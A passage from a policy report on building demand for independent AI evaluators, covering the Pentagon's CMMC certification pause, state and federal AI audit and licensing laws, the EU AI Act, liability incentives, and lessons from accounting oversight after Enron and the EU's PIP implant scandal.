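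The Pentagon had to create a supply of assessors as well as demand for them. It gave The Cyber AB an unpaid contract to authorise assessment firms, each of which must first pass a government security assessment. Another organisation trains and certifies the individual assessors. By December 2025 there were 92 authorised firms and 633 certified assessors, according to GAO. In August 2026 The Cyber AB counted more than 110 firms, more than 1,100 assessors and about 2,000 certified contractors. A purchasing rule can therefore attract people into an assessment profession even before most contracts enforce it.

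The second phase of the scheme was due to begin on 10 November 2026 and would have made outside certification a general condition of relevant new contracts. The Pentagon suspended that phase on 13 July and ordered a 60-day review. In September it told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the second phase was still on hold in mid-November, although a task force had outlined possible reforms.

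### Were there too few assessors?

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said that more than 100,000 companies needed assessments and only about 100 assessors could provide them, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*.

Her comparison overstates the shortage. The 100 assessors were firms, with about ten certified people each. About 80,000 contractors need this level of certification, according to ExecutiveGov. They didn't all need it by November, because the requirement would have entered new contracts over several years.

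Assessors also seem to have had spare capacity. ISI Defense's *CMMC Bottleneck* reports that they completed 125 certifications in February 2026 but could have completed 1,496. It attributes the gap to contractors who were not ready for certification and used assessors for advice and practice runs instead. ISI sells help with preparation, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation. CyberSheath, another vendor, claimed that assessors were booking work six to nine months ahead. Both claims could be true if unready contractors had reserved later dates.

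Even at full capacity, though, 1,496 certifications a month would have been too few in the long run. Since each certificate lasts three years, keeping 80,000 companies certified takes

80,000 ÷ 36 ≈ 2,220 assessments a month

The number of assessors grew by about three quarters between December and August. If monthly capacity had grown by the same proportion from its February level, it would have reached about 2,600. That is probably too high, because some of the new assessors had already qualified by February. Still, The Cyber AB's forecast of enough assessors by the end of 2028 is not absurd. Assessors could not have certified everyone by November 2026, but they might well have managed the gradual introduction that the Pentagon had planned before it halted the scheme.

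GAO warned in March that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials could have waived the requirement for particular contracts, but GAO pointed out that frequent waivers would undermine the scheme.

### Why the cost mattered more

Published cost estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The Pentagon estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. PreVeil's *CMMC Reform RFI Proposal* puts the outside assessment at $30,000 to $50,000 for a small or medium-sized company. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) report the Small Business Administration's estimates of a small firm's total compliance cost, which are about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment.

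So about two thirds of the higher figure remains even without an outside assessment. Much of the money goes on secure software, documents and staff time, which the existing rules already required. Some companies had presumably avoided those costs by not complying, and the assessments could have exposed them. Others had a fair complaint about the expense. One five-person company told Congress that it had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, repairs and the assessment, or nearly $40,000 per employee.

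Contractors also say that officials mark too much information as sensitive, which forces companies to secure whole systems to protect a few details. According to one contractor who testified, the task force agreed that clearer marking would do the most to reduce the number of companies that face these costs. An AI purchasing rule could have the same problem. If it covered every product that contains a language model, thousands of small vendors would have to pay for evaluations of products such as email assistants. A narrower rule could require the developer of the underlying model to have it evaluated once, and require separate tests only for products that make important decisions.

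During the pause, contractors assess themselves, and the government checks a selected few, according to the DoD CIO. Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program* notes that a company that lies about its security can face a fraud claim. But the same threat existed before 2019, when the inspector general found widespread gaps. The Cyber AB admits that its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the later outside ones, and suggests this is because security staff do not like to report their own failures to their bosses. The Cyber AB has an interest in outside assessments, but its explanation of how honest people produce flattering results seems believable.

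Davies also wants to rely less on point-in-time assessments, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Such assessments are even less reliable for AI, because a vendor can replace the model behind a product overnight. A three-year certificate for an AI system would mean little unless it required new tests after important changes.

### What the pause did to the assessors

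Some demand for certification has survived. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that 78.2% of defence contractors surveyed in summer 2026 said they were still working towards certification or already had it. Only 23.3% of the large contractors that hire others said they were relaxing their own requirements, though 39.5% had not decided. Redspin, which ran the survey, sells certification assessments, and firms that care about certification were probably more likely to answer. But large contractors can clearly continue to impose a requirement after the government drops it.

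Assessment firms are in a weaker position. About 80% of them are small businesses, and they had to meet the same security standard at their own expense. They had already waited through a redesign, announced in 2021, that kept the scheme largely on hold until late 2024, according to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review*. The Cyber AB warned that the firms would not survive another long delay. Davies announced the suspension before her office had told The Cyber AB about it.

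The vaccine donors had pledged a fixed sum in return for supply. The Pentagon promised assessors only that its rules would bring them customers, and it could change those rules at will. Anyone considering starting an AI evaluation company because of a purchasing rule would have reason to heavily discount the demand expected from it. A government could reduce that risk by guaranteeing to buy a minimum number of evaluations, or by paying assessors to stay available during a review.

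The Pentagon could also rely on an existing profession, accounting. That same September, its leaders told it to accept certification by independent accounting firms in place of some of its own reviews of contractors' business systems, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting, Fixed Pricing*. The Pentagon was therefore not opposed to outside assessors in general. Accountants already have many other clients, so the government can use them without having to support a new industry.

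| | SOC 2 | FedRAMP | CMMC with an outside assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cost | Tens of thousands of dollars for a small company | Tens of thousands of dollars to millions | $30,000–$50,000 for the assessment alone at a smaller company |
| Time | Three to 12 months of evidence for a Type 2 report | Often a year or more under the original process | Waits of six to nine months, according to one vendor |
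| Supply of assessors | Any licensed accounting firm with suitable staff | About 40 recognised firms | More than 110 firms and 1,100 assessors |
| Who chooses and pays | The vendor | The cloud company | The contractor |

### Can a buyer press a developer it needs?

A developer will accept an evaluation if refusing would cost it more. If *π* is its profit from a customer and *q* is the chance that the customer would leave over a refusal, the developer agrees when

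*qπ* > *c*

where *c* is the cost of the evaluation, including any delay and the risk of leaked secrets. Suppose a bank brings a developer $8 million in yearly profit, and an audit would cost the developer $1 million. If the bank could easily move to another model, and there is a 50% chance that it would, refusing costs the developer an expected $4 million. If the bank has built its software around this model and the chance is only 5%, refusing costs $400,000, and the developer says no.

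Buyers gain bargaining power and save money by requiring the same audit. If ten such banks all require it, refusal costs the developer an expected $4 million, even though each bank has only a 5% chance of leaving. The audit still costs $1 million. A common standard helps less if the developer mainly fears exposing its secrets or delaying a release, because *c* could then be far above the auditor's fee.

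Governments are large customers, but they can't always get AI developers to accept their terms. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1. A developer that sells at that price loses almost no immediate revenue if an agency leaves, although it may lose valuable later business. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions on the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, even though it risked losing its government customers, and the Pentagon turned to OpenAI. Although the dispute was about use of the model, not evaluation, it shows that a developer may refuse one of the world's largest buyers on a point it considers important, and that such a buyer can find another supplier when rivals offer comparable models.

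CMMC shows a different limit on buyers' power. The Pentagon could replace almost any single small contractor, but not thousands of them at once. Michael Duffey, its head of acquisition, said the pause would keep companies from leaving when the military most needed them. Even a very large buyer will find it hard to enforce a requirement that many of its suppliers would fail. AI developers are unlikely to leave the market because of the fee, since an evaluation is cheap relative to their revenue. But because there are so few of them, they could more easily refuse together, knowing that a government that wants the best models has only a handful of suppliers to choose from.

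### Harm to people outside the contract

SOC 2, FedRAMP and CMMC all protect information that the buyer owns or is responsible for. A buyer that skips the assessment may have its own secrets stolen, which is a much stronger reason to insist on one than the risk of harm to strangers.

Suppose an employer buys software to screen job applicants, and the software wrongly rejects 1,000 qualified people a year. Each of them loses $5,000 in earnings, or $5 million in total, while the employer expects to pay $200,000 in legal claims. A $300,000 evaluation would solve the problem, but it would save the employer at most $200,000 in claims, and perhaps a little more through better hiring, so the employer has no financial reason to pay for it.

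Public buyers have wider duties, and M-25-21 directs agencies' attention to the people their systems affect. But an agency tests for harm from its own use of a system. A language model's ability to help someone attack a power grid doesn't affect how well it sorts a city's housing applications, and the city can buy a heavily restricted version while the developer sells a more capable one to others. The city could refuse to buy until the developer produced an independent report on such dangers, but it would then be spending its residents' money to protect people who mostly live elsewhere. That spending is easier to justify for a national government that commissions the evaluation directly.

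## Government licensing and mandatory audits

Donors, insurers and customers can give a developer reasons to accept an evaluation, but only a law can oblige it to. People use the word "licensing" for several kinds of law, and Britain's yearly car test combines three of them. The government authorises garages to do the test, most owners of cars more than three years old must have them tested every year, and an owner generally can't drive a car that has failed. If the government only authorised garages, careful drivers might still pay for tests, but the garages would have no guaranteed customers. If it only required tests, drivers could choose the most lenient garage.

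A government can approve AI evaluators, require developers to have their models evaluated, or forbid them to release a model without a licence. American states have not yet combined these powers. California will approve evaluators, but developers will not have to hire them. Illinois will require audits, which can be done by firms without any official approval.

### Approving evaluators

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026 and creates an official status for independent verification organisations (IVOs). According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for approving IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider whether applicants employ enough technical experts, manage conflicts of interest, and can reach conclusions without the assessed company controlling them. An IVO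 may charge that company a market rate, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

The act states that it does not require any developer to hire an IVO, and the office of its author, Senator McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. An approved IVO therefore gets a credential but no guaranteed customers. Still, a hospital or insurer that wants an independent evaluation could ask for one from a state-approved IVO instead of judging evaluators itself.

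A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must list the standards they use and describe their services in up to 500 words, but they do not have to pass a test, so registration does not prove competence.

The law sets some rules for auditors' conduct. Auditors may not audit their own work, assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months, or seek a job there during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait a year after the audit before taking a job at the company, but the final version lets them apply as soon as the audit ends. If auditors break the rules, the state can remove them from the register and refer them to the Attorney General.

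A covered audit is one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can write working exploits might not count, so an evaluator such as METR could probably do much of its work without registering. The auditor must give its report to the audited company, but the law does not require anyone to publish it.

Connecticut is trying something similar on a smaller scale. Its Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five organisations for a pilot, according to Connecticut General Assembly (2026) analysts. The original version, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in May 2026, was meant to test whether third parties could help ensure compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. A substantially similar version replaced it in June. BABL AI, an auditing firm, gave the original pilot's start date as 1 July 2027. Fathom describes the scheme as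 voluntary, so the state may learn how to choose evaluators without learning whether companies will pay for them.

Virginia has ordered a study of licensing for independent verification organisations, and the study could lead to a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. An Ohio bill from December 2025 would create a voluntary licence.

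### The Illinois audit requirement

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The bill had passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit requirement only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The revenue condition could exempt a developer such as Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritize outside customers, even if it built one of the world's most capable models.

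From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must hire an auditor every year. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its public documents. It may require the auditor to read these documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with any redactions needed to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. State officials also receive a redacted copy. The developer must explain the redactions as far as it can. METR can publicly dispute redactions at Anthropic, but the act does not expressly give auditors that right.

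The audit mainly checks whether the company follows the safety framework it has published, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. But the same part of the act forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in one incident. If a developer publicly claims that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, a thorough auditor has good reason to examine the tests behind that claim.

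A bad report does not stop the developer from releasing its model. The Attorney General can sue a developer that breaks its own framework or skips the audit, but the penalty is capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An audit at the moderate level that Brundage and colleagues describe costs $1 million or more, so a developer could in theory save money by skipping its first audit and paying the fine, though the bad publicity would probably outweigh the savings.

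The state will not approve the auditors. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The act does not specify whether other business between them counts as a financial interest. Neither Accenture nor Anthropic has announced that Accenture holds Anthropic shares, but Accenture has built a consulting practice around Claude, so the two companies and a critic could reasonably disagree about whether Accenture qualifies to audit Anthropic.

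California's criteria could help settle such disputes, but they are due on the day the Illinois requirement takes effect. Developers may therefore have to choose their first auditors before California has approved any IVOs.

### Disclosure rules in New York and Europe

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers much the same companies as Illinois's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds in New York's amended act and in California's frontier law, SB 53. Both require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Illinois goes further by also requiring a yearly independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

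Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a difference between disclosure and verification, and classifies parts of the European Union's AI Act as disclosure. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. Developers of these models have had to evaluate them since August 2025, but they may do so themselves.

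The code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, goes further by calling for independent evaluations where qualified evaluators are available. No authority approves evaluators for this purpose, so a developer can easily say that it found none. An official list would make that harder. Approving evaluators can therefore increase demand for them as well as supply, if another law already requires evaluations whenever a suitable evaluator is available.

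European regulators also have stronger powers after a bad result. The European Commission, whose enforcement powers began in August 2026, can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict or withdraw the model. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 200 times Illinois's maximum penalty for a single violation.

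### Licences to release a model

Under a licensing system, a developer could not release a model until a regulator approved it. None of the state laws above requires such approval. The Illinois law looks most like licensing, because from January 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement. But the statement lists names, addresses and major owners, and officials do not evaluate the model. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

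The European Union requires checks before sale for some high-risk uses of AI, including some in medical devices. An outside body must do some of these checks, and companies can do the rest themselves. The EU has postponed these requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

China requires the providers of many public chatbots to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. Providers can do the assessment themselves, and much of it concerns forbidden content. Requiring a licence to release a model therefore does not necessarily create demand for independent evaluators.

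When a licence depends on an outside evaluation, a bad result has immediate consequences, which gives developers more reason to fix faults but also more reason to put pressure on the evaluator. If a model would earn $200 million a month, a three-month delay costs $600 million in revenue, hundreds of times the fee for a thorough audit. Protecting evaluators from this pressure therefore matters more under such a system than in Illinois, where a developer can publish a bad report and continue selling its model.

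### The federal proposals

Two federal proposals would license evaluators and have them assess frontier models. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. A draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, released in June, would have CAISI license most IVOs to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues still listed both as proposals in late 2026. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse unless reintroduced.

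If assessments are six months apart and a developer releases a model every two months, it will release about three models between assessments, and customers could use one of them for months before an IVO examined it. More frequent assessments would require many more evaluators. Instead, an IVO could examine how the developer makes release decisions, and could repeat technical tests only after important changes.

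A federal law could also spare developers a separate audit in Illinois. Under the state act, a developer that complies with a designated federal rule is treated as complying with the state's requirements, but only if the federal rule requires audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. Congress could still override state law directly with a weaker law.

| Law or proposal | Who is covered | How often and from when | Who approves evaluators | What can follow a bad result |
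|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Evaluators that apply for IVO status | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Government Operations Agency | No penalty for the developer under this act |
| California AB 1405 | Sellers of audits of compliance with state law | Registration required from 1 January 2029 | The same agency registers them | The company receives recommendations |
| Connecticut pilot | Up to five verifiers and companies that volunteer | Original version due to start in July 2027 | Department of Consumer Protection | Companies take part voluntarily |
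| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Every year from 1 January 2028 | Nobody | Publication with redactions; possible penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same developers as Illinois | Disclosure from 1 January 2027; no audit | Nobody | No audit result |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Large frontier developers | Every six months if enacted | Department of Commerce | Not yet law |
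| Great American AI Act draft | Frontier models | No date in force | Mainly CAISI | Not yet law |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Models above 10²⁵ operations; the code covers only signatories | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Nobody, for general-purpose models | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; restriction or withdrawal |

### The White House accord

The alternative to these laws is a pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, developers should monitor risks, set up internal controls, and hire outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. Internal teams should then fix any problems, and an independent board committee should oversee the response, according to Desai.

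The accord does not define what makes an assessor independent. A developer could hire a firm that also sells it consulting, let the firm examine one narrow control, and plausibly claim to have kept its promise. No regulator enforces the accord, and companies that ignore it face no penalty. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and might do so if a developer falsely claimed to have been audited. But it would have more trouble proving that a company had broken a promise this vague.

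The accord's main advantage is speed. Illinois gives developers until 2028 to hire an auditor, whereas OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators less than two months after signing the accord, and cited the accord in its announcement. OpenAI had promised to host embedded evaluators before the accord, so it may have signed those agreements anyway. A voluntary scheme also lets companies try different arrangements before a legislature sets the rules.

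### Legal protection for companies that pass

A government can also reward evaluation without requiring it. The original 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have protected a company from civil lawsuits over harm caused by AI that a state-designated private body had certified (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations*, 2025). Fathom was the source of the bill (California Senate Rules Committee, *California AI Standards and Safety Commission*, 2026). Legislators later dropped the immunity. They also dropped a plan, which a California Assembly committee had considered in 2026, for a new commission that would have set both minimum and advanced standards.

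The final act offers much less. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A company could cite its audit to the jury as evidence that it took reasonable care, and the victim could reply that the audit did not cover the fault that caused the harm. Courts generally admit relevant evidence anyway, so the clause may change little.

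Supporters of stronger protection say it rewards care and gives companies a reason to buy evaluations. A speaker at Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* in December 2025 made the general point that companies respond very quickly to incentives. Critics answer that stronger protection could shield negligent companies and leave victims without compensation. Which side is right depends largely on how good the evaluators are.

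Suppose a company's AI agent could cause $50 million of harm, for which the company would be liable. The chance of this harm is 1% a year if the company takes proper precautions, which cost $600,000 a year, and 3% if it doesn't. A careful company always gets a certificate, but a lenient evaluator also certifies a careless company 80% of the time. The table shows each company's expected yearly cost, excluding the evaluation fee.

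| | No certificate | Certificate cuts damages by a fifth | Certificate gives full immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful company | $1.1 million | $1 million | $600,000 |
| Careless company | $1.5 million | $1.26 million | $300,000 |

Without certificates, the company saves money by being careful. The same is true if a certificate cuts damages by a fifth. But full immunity makes carelessness cheaper, because the company will probably get a certificate anyway. If *s* is the chance that a careless company passes, its expected cost under full immunity is

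(1 − *s*) × $1.5 million

This is more than the careful company's $600,000 only when *s* is below 60%. With a strict evaluator that passes 10% of careless companies, the careless company would expect to pay $1.35 million, so immunity would strengthen its reason to take precautions.

Smaller rewards are safer but may not persuade many companies to buy evaluations. In this example, the one-fifth reduction saves a careful company $100,000 a year, well below the $300,000 minimum that Brundage and colleagues give for their lowest level of audit. Full immunity saves it $500,000, which would cover that fee. So a reward big enough to create demand may also be big enough to do harm if the evaluators are lenient.

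A legislature could reduce this danger by limiting protection to what the evaluator tested. If a company's agent had passed a test for data leaks, the protection would not apply in a lawsuit over the agent sending money to a fraudster. The law could also remove the protection if the company had hidden evidence from its evaluator. Both conditions would make the protection harder to abuse but also less valuable to companies.

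### The case for regulatory markets

The IVO model owes much to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves lack accountability. Under their proposal, the government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods.

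For example, a government could require that customer-service agents reveal personal data in no more than one in a million conversations. One private regulator might require frequent hostile tests, while another might limit the data an agent can access. If each regulator's clients handled a total of 100 million conversations a year, the limit for each would be 100 leaks. If the first regulator's clients had 60 leaks and the second's had 300, officials could see that the second was failing without understanding either method in detail.

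This arrangement is attractive for common, measurable failures but works much less well for catastrophes. If ten frontier developers each had a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, officials would expect one about every 100 years. They could not wait that long to find out which private regulator was lax, so they would have to inspect each regulator's methods, which would require much of the expertise they were trying to do without.

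California has adopted only part of the idea. Unlike IVOs, Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would be guaranteed customers. They would also have more power, since they would design rules and enforce them on their clients. Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers decide which risks need attention and IVOs check only whether a system meets set requirements. This gives private bodies less chance to put their own priorities ahead of the public's, but leaves legislators with more technical work.

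### Would evaluators compete to be lenient?

Licensing alone does not stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator. A licence sets a minimum standard, but evaluators can still compete for clients by being only as strict as they must be to keep their licence. California and Illinois ban fees that depend on the result, but this does not prevent such competition.

Supporters can reply that evaluators would fear losing their licences. Suppose an evaluator would gain $500,000 in future work by passing a dangerous system. Officials recheck one evaluation in 20, always recognise an improper pass, and respond by withdrawing a licence worth $20 million in future profits. The expected penalty is

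0.05 × $20 million = $1 million

so the evaluator does better by being honest. Rechecking only one in 50 would reduce the expected penalty to $400,000 and reverse the result.

The threat of removal also has to be credible, and officials may hesitate to remove a team if it is one of only two in the country that can inspect a large training run. Regulators need staff too. According to Fathom, Brundage told the congressional briefing that the US body that oversees financial auditors employs about 800 people, which is probably more than work in the whole field of AI assurance. California's act directs an agency to develop procedures for suspending IVOs but does not require the agency to recheck their evaluations.

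States could also use lenient rules to compete for evaluators or developers. The Illinois act limits this by accepting only federal rules as equivalents, so a developer cannot avoid the Illinois audit by opting into an easier scheme in another state.

### Small evaluators and immature tests

Licences can keep out good small evaluators along with bad ones. Suppose a licence requires an evaluator to spend $200,000 a year on applications, secure premises, insurance and record-keeping. That is 20% of the income of a university spin-off that earns $1 million a year, but 0.4% for a firm that earns $50 million. The field is already short of competent people, so a costly licence could reduce the supply of evaluators just as mandatory audits increased demand for them.

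California tries to keep the burden on auditors low. Its registration fees cannot exceed the cost of running the register, and universities and non-profits can apply to become IVOs. But registered auditors must keep records for at least ten years. Licensed accountants can satisfy the law's rules on independence and reports by following their own profession's standards, an option other auditors do not have. This avoids duplication for firms that already follow strict rules. It may also draw work towards large accounting firms, which know how to examine controls but may know little about how to judge whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Illinois lets auditors contract with technical experts, so an accounting firm and a specialist team could work together.

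Another objection is that governments are approving evaluators before anyone knows what a good evaluation is. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards, and warned that a register would encourage poor audits and create distrust, according to Citizen Portal. The Chamber represents companies that might have to pay for audits, but its concern is reasonable. The Transparency Coalition's chief executive told the same hearing that business would not work without audited accounts. That comparison doesn't fully answer the objection, because AI evaluators have no agreed rules for what counts as a dangerous model, as accountants do for what counts as revenue.

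Some audits do not need a mature science. An auditor in Illinois can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised even if experts disagree about how good those tests are. SB 813 leaves the technical criteria to an agency that must revise them as methods improve, so legislators do not have to write a particular test into law. But the state should be more cautious about attaching legal protection to a certificate, since a court or a customer might treat a pass as evidence of safety that current tests cannot provide.

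### Frontier models or everyday uses?

Kalkar and colleagues object that most of these proposals focus on frontier developers and catastrophic risks. An auditor in Illinois could examine how a developer prevents its model from helping with a cyberattack, while nobody examines an employer's use of the same model to reject job applicants. They want evaluators to judge a specific version of a model in a specific use and to reassess it after important changes, because a finding about one use may be wrong for another. Respondents to a survey they cite found IVOs useful mainly for high-risk uses where harm would be severe or hard to reverse, or where existing oversight was inadequate.

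There is still a good argument for starting with frontier developers. They are few and rich, and a fault in one of their models can affect thousands of products. Evaluating the AI systems of 5,000 companies at $50,000 each would cost $250 million a year, about 36 times the $7 million needed to begin auditing seven frontier developers at a moderate level. The field doesn't have enough people to do 5,000 evaluations a year, and many of them would be of products that can do little harm.

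But the two kinds of evaluation need partly different people. An employment lawyer and a statistician can check whether hiring software unfairly rejects older applicants, but neither would be much use in a test of biological weapons knowledge. Requiring evaluations of hiring software would therefore take fewer staff away from frontier work than one would expect from the total cost. SB 813 is broad enough to allow these evaluations, since its definition of an IVO covers assessments of any AI system or model, but California would need a separate law to require them.

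## What happened when law required independent checks: accounting, medical devices and aircraft

No developer has been audited under the Illinois law yet, and the first audits are not due until 2028. Older laws give a better idea of what a mandate does over time. Listed companies in the United States, medical device makers in Europe and aircraft manufacturers have had compulsory checks for decades. In each case, a scandal led legislators to change who supervised the checkers.

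### Accounting after Enron

Since the 1930s, American companies that sell shares to the public have had to hire independent accountants to audit their financial statements. This gave accounting firms steady demand, but for nearly 25 years before 2002 the firms mostly supervised one another through peer review. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen could have lost both kinds of income by reporting honestly on Enron's accounts. Enron had kept large debts out of those accounts, and its bankruptcy in December 2001 soon led to Andersen's collapse.

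Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Every firm that audits a listed company must register with the board, which writes auditing standards, inspects firms, and can fine or ban them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years.

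Inspectors review some of an accounting firm's audits, often the riskier ones, without repeating them in full. They read the working papers to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. Suppose a company reported $100 million in sales to a new customer, and the auditor never confirmed that the customer existed. The inspectors would record a deficiency even if the sales later proved genuine.

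Listed companies pay for most of this through a compulsory fee based on their market value, which they owe regardless of what the inspectors think of their auditors. The act pools only the money for checking auditors, so each company still pays for its own audit. To weaken managers' influence, it requires a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor. It also bars auditors from selling their audit clients bookkeeping, financial software design and several other services. Auditors can still sell those services to everyone else, and can give audit clients tax advice if the committee approves.

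DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients left the market. Those that left were of lower quality than those that stayed, judging by their peer reviews, inspection reports and compliance with the board's rules. Their clients' new auditors were more likely than the old ones to warn that a company might not survive. This may be because auditors are more cautious about companies they don't know, but the pattern fits DeFond and Lennox's conclusion that inspections improved auditing by driving out weak firms.

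Some countries refused to let the board inspect local auditors of companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared these auditors with foreign auditors whom the board could inspect. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that companies might not survive and reported more weaknesses in financial controls. Countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways, but the two studies' findings are consistent.

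Inspections have not ended poor auditing. The board found that auditors lacked sufficient evidence in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024, though these figures overstate the rate across all audits because the board picks riskier ones to inspect. In 2024 the SEC shut down BF Borgers, a registered auditor, over substandard work that went into more than 1,500 company filings. Board employees who left for KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, also obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and KPMG revised its papers for those audits. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over staff cheating on exams.

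Complying with the act also cost far more than officials had predicted. Companies had to report on their internal financial controls, and auditors had to check those reports. The SEC had expected the reports to cost an average company about $91,000 a year, but a 2005 survey of mostly large companies found an average first-year cost of about $4.4 million. The SEC's figure left out auditors' fees and covered smaller companies too, but it was clearly much too low. In 2007 the board adopted a simpler standard for auditors, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from the auditor's check of their controls.

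### Europe's notified bodies and the PIP implants

In Europe, a manufacturer of a medium- or high-risk medical device must obtain a certificate from a notified body before selling it. Notified bodies are organisations, mostly private, that national governments approve to assess products. The manufacturer chooses one and pays its fees.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, had approval to fill its breast implants with medical-grade silicone, but for years it used a cheaper industrial kind in many of them. The notified body, TÜV Rheinland, audited the company and missed the fraud, which came to light in 2010 after an unusual number of implants ruptured. According to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions*, the fraud went undetected for so long because nobody had tested the implants in a laboratory and the notified body always announced its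 audits in advance. Notified bodies had the legal power to arrive unannounced, but according to EU Monitor, which tracks European legislation, they had never used it.

The problems went beyond PIP. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) describes large differences in how national authorities approved and supervised notified bodies, and in how thoroughly those bodies examined clinical evidence. A manufacturer could choose a notified body in any member state, so a weak authority in one country could put patients throughout the EU at risk.

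Governments tightened supervision before they changed the main law. In 2013 and 2014, teams from several countries and the European Commission carried out 25 joint assessments of notified bodies. These assessments were voluntary at first, but the Commission then made them compulsory. The legal news service Out-Law reported that by April 2014 more than 40 notified bodies had procedures for unannounced audits or were completing them. The Commission acknowledged at the time that it had no reliable information on how many unannounced audits had taken place or what they had achieved.

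Stricter supervision reduced the number of notified bodies. Clinica's *EU notified body numbers still yet to bottom out* (2015) reported a fall from 73 to 63 in a year under the main device law. Some of the bodies that left may have been the weakest, as with American auditors, but nobody seems to have compared them with those that stayed.

### The certification backlog

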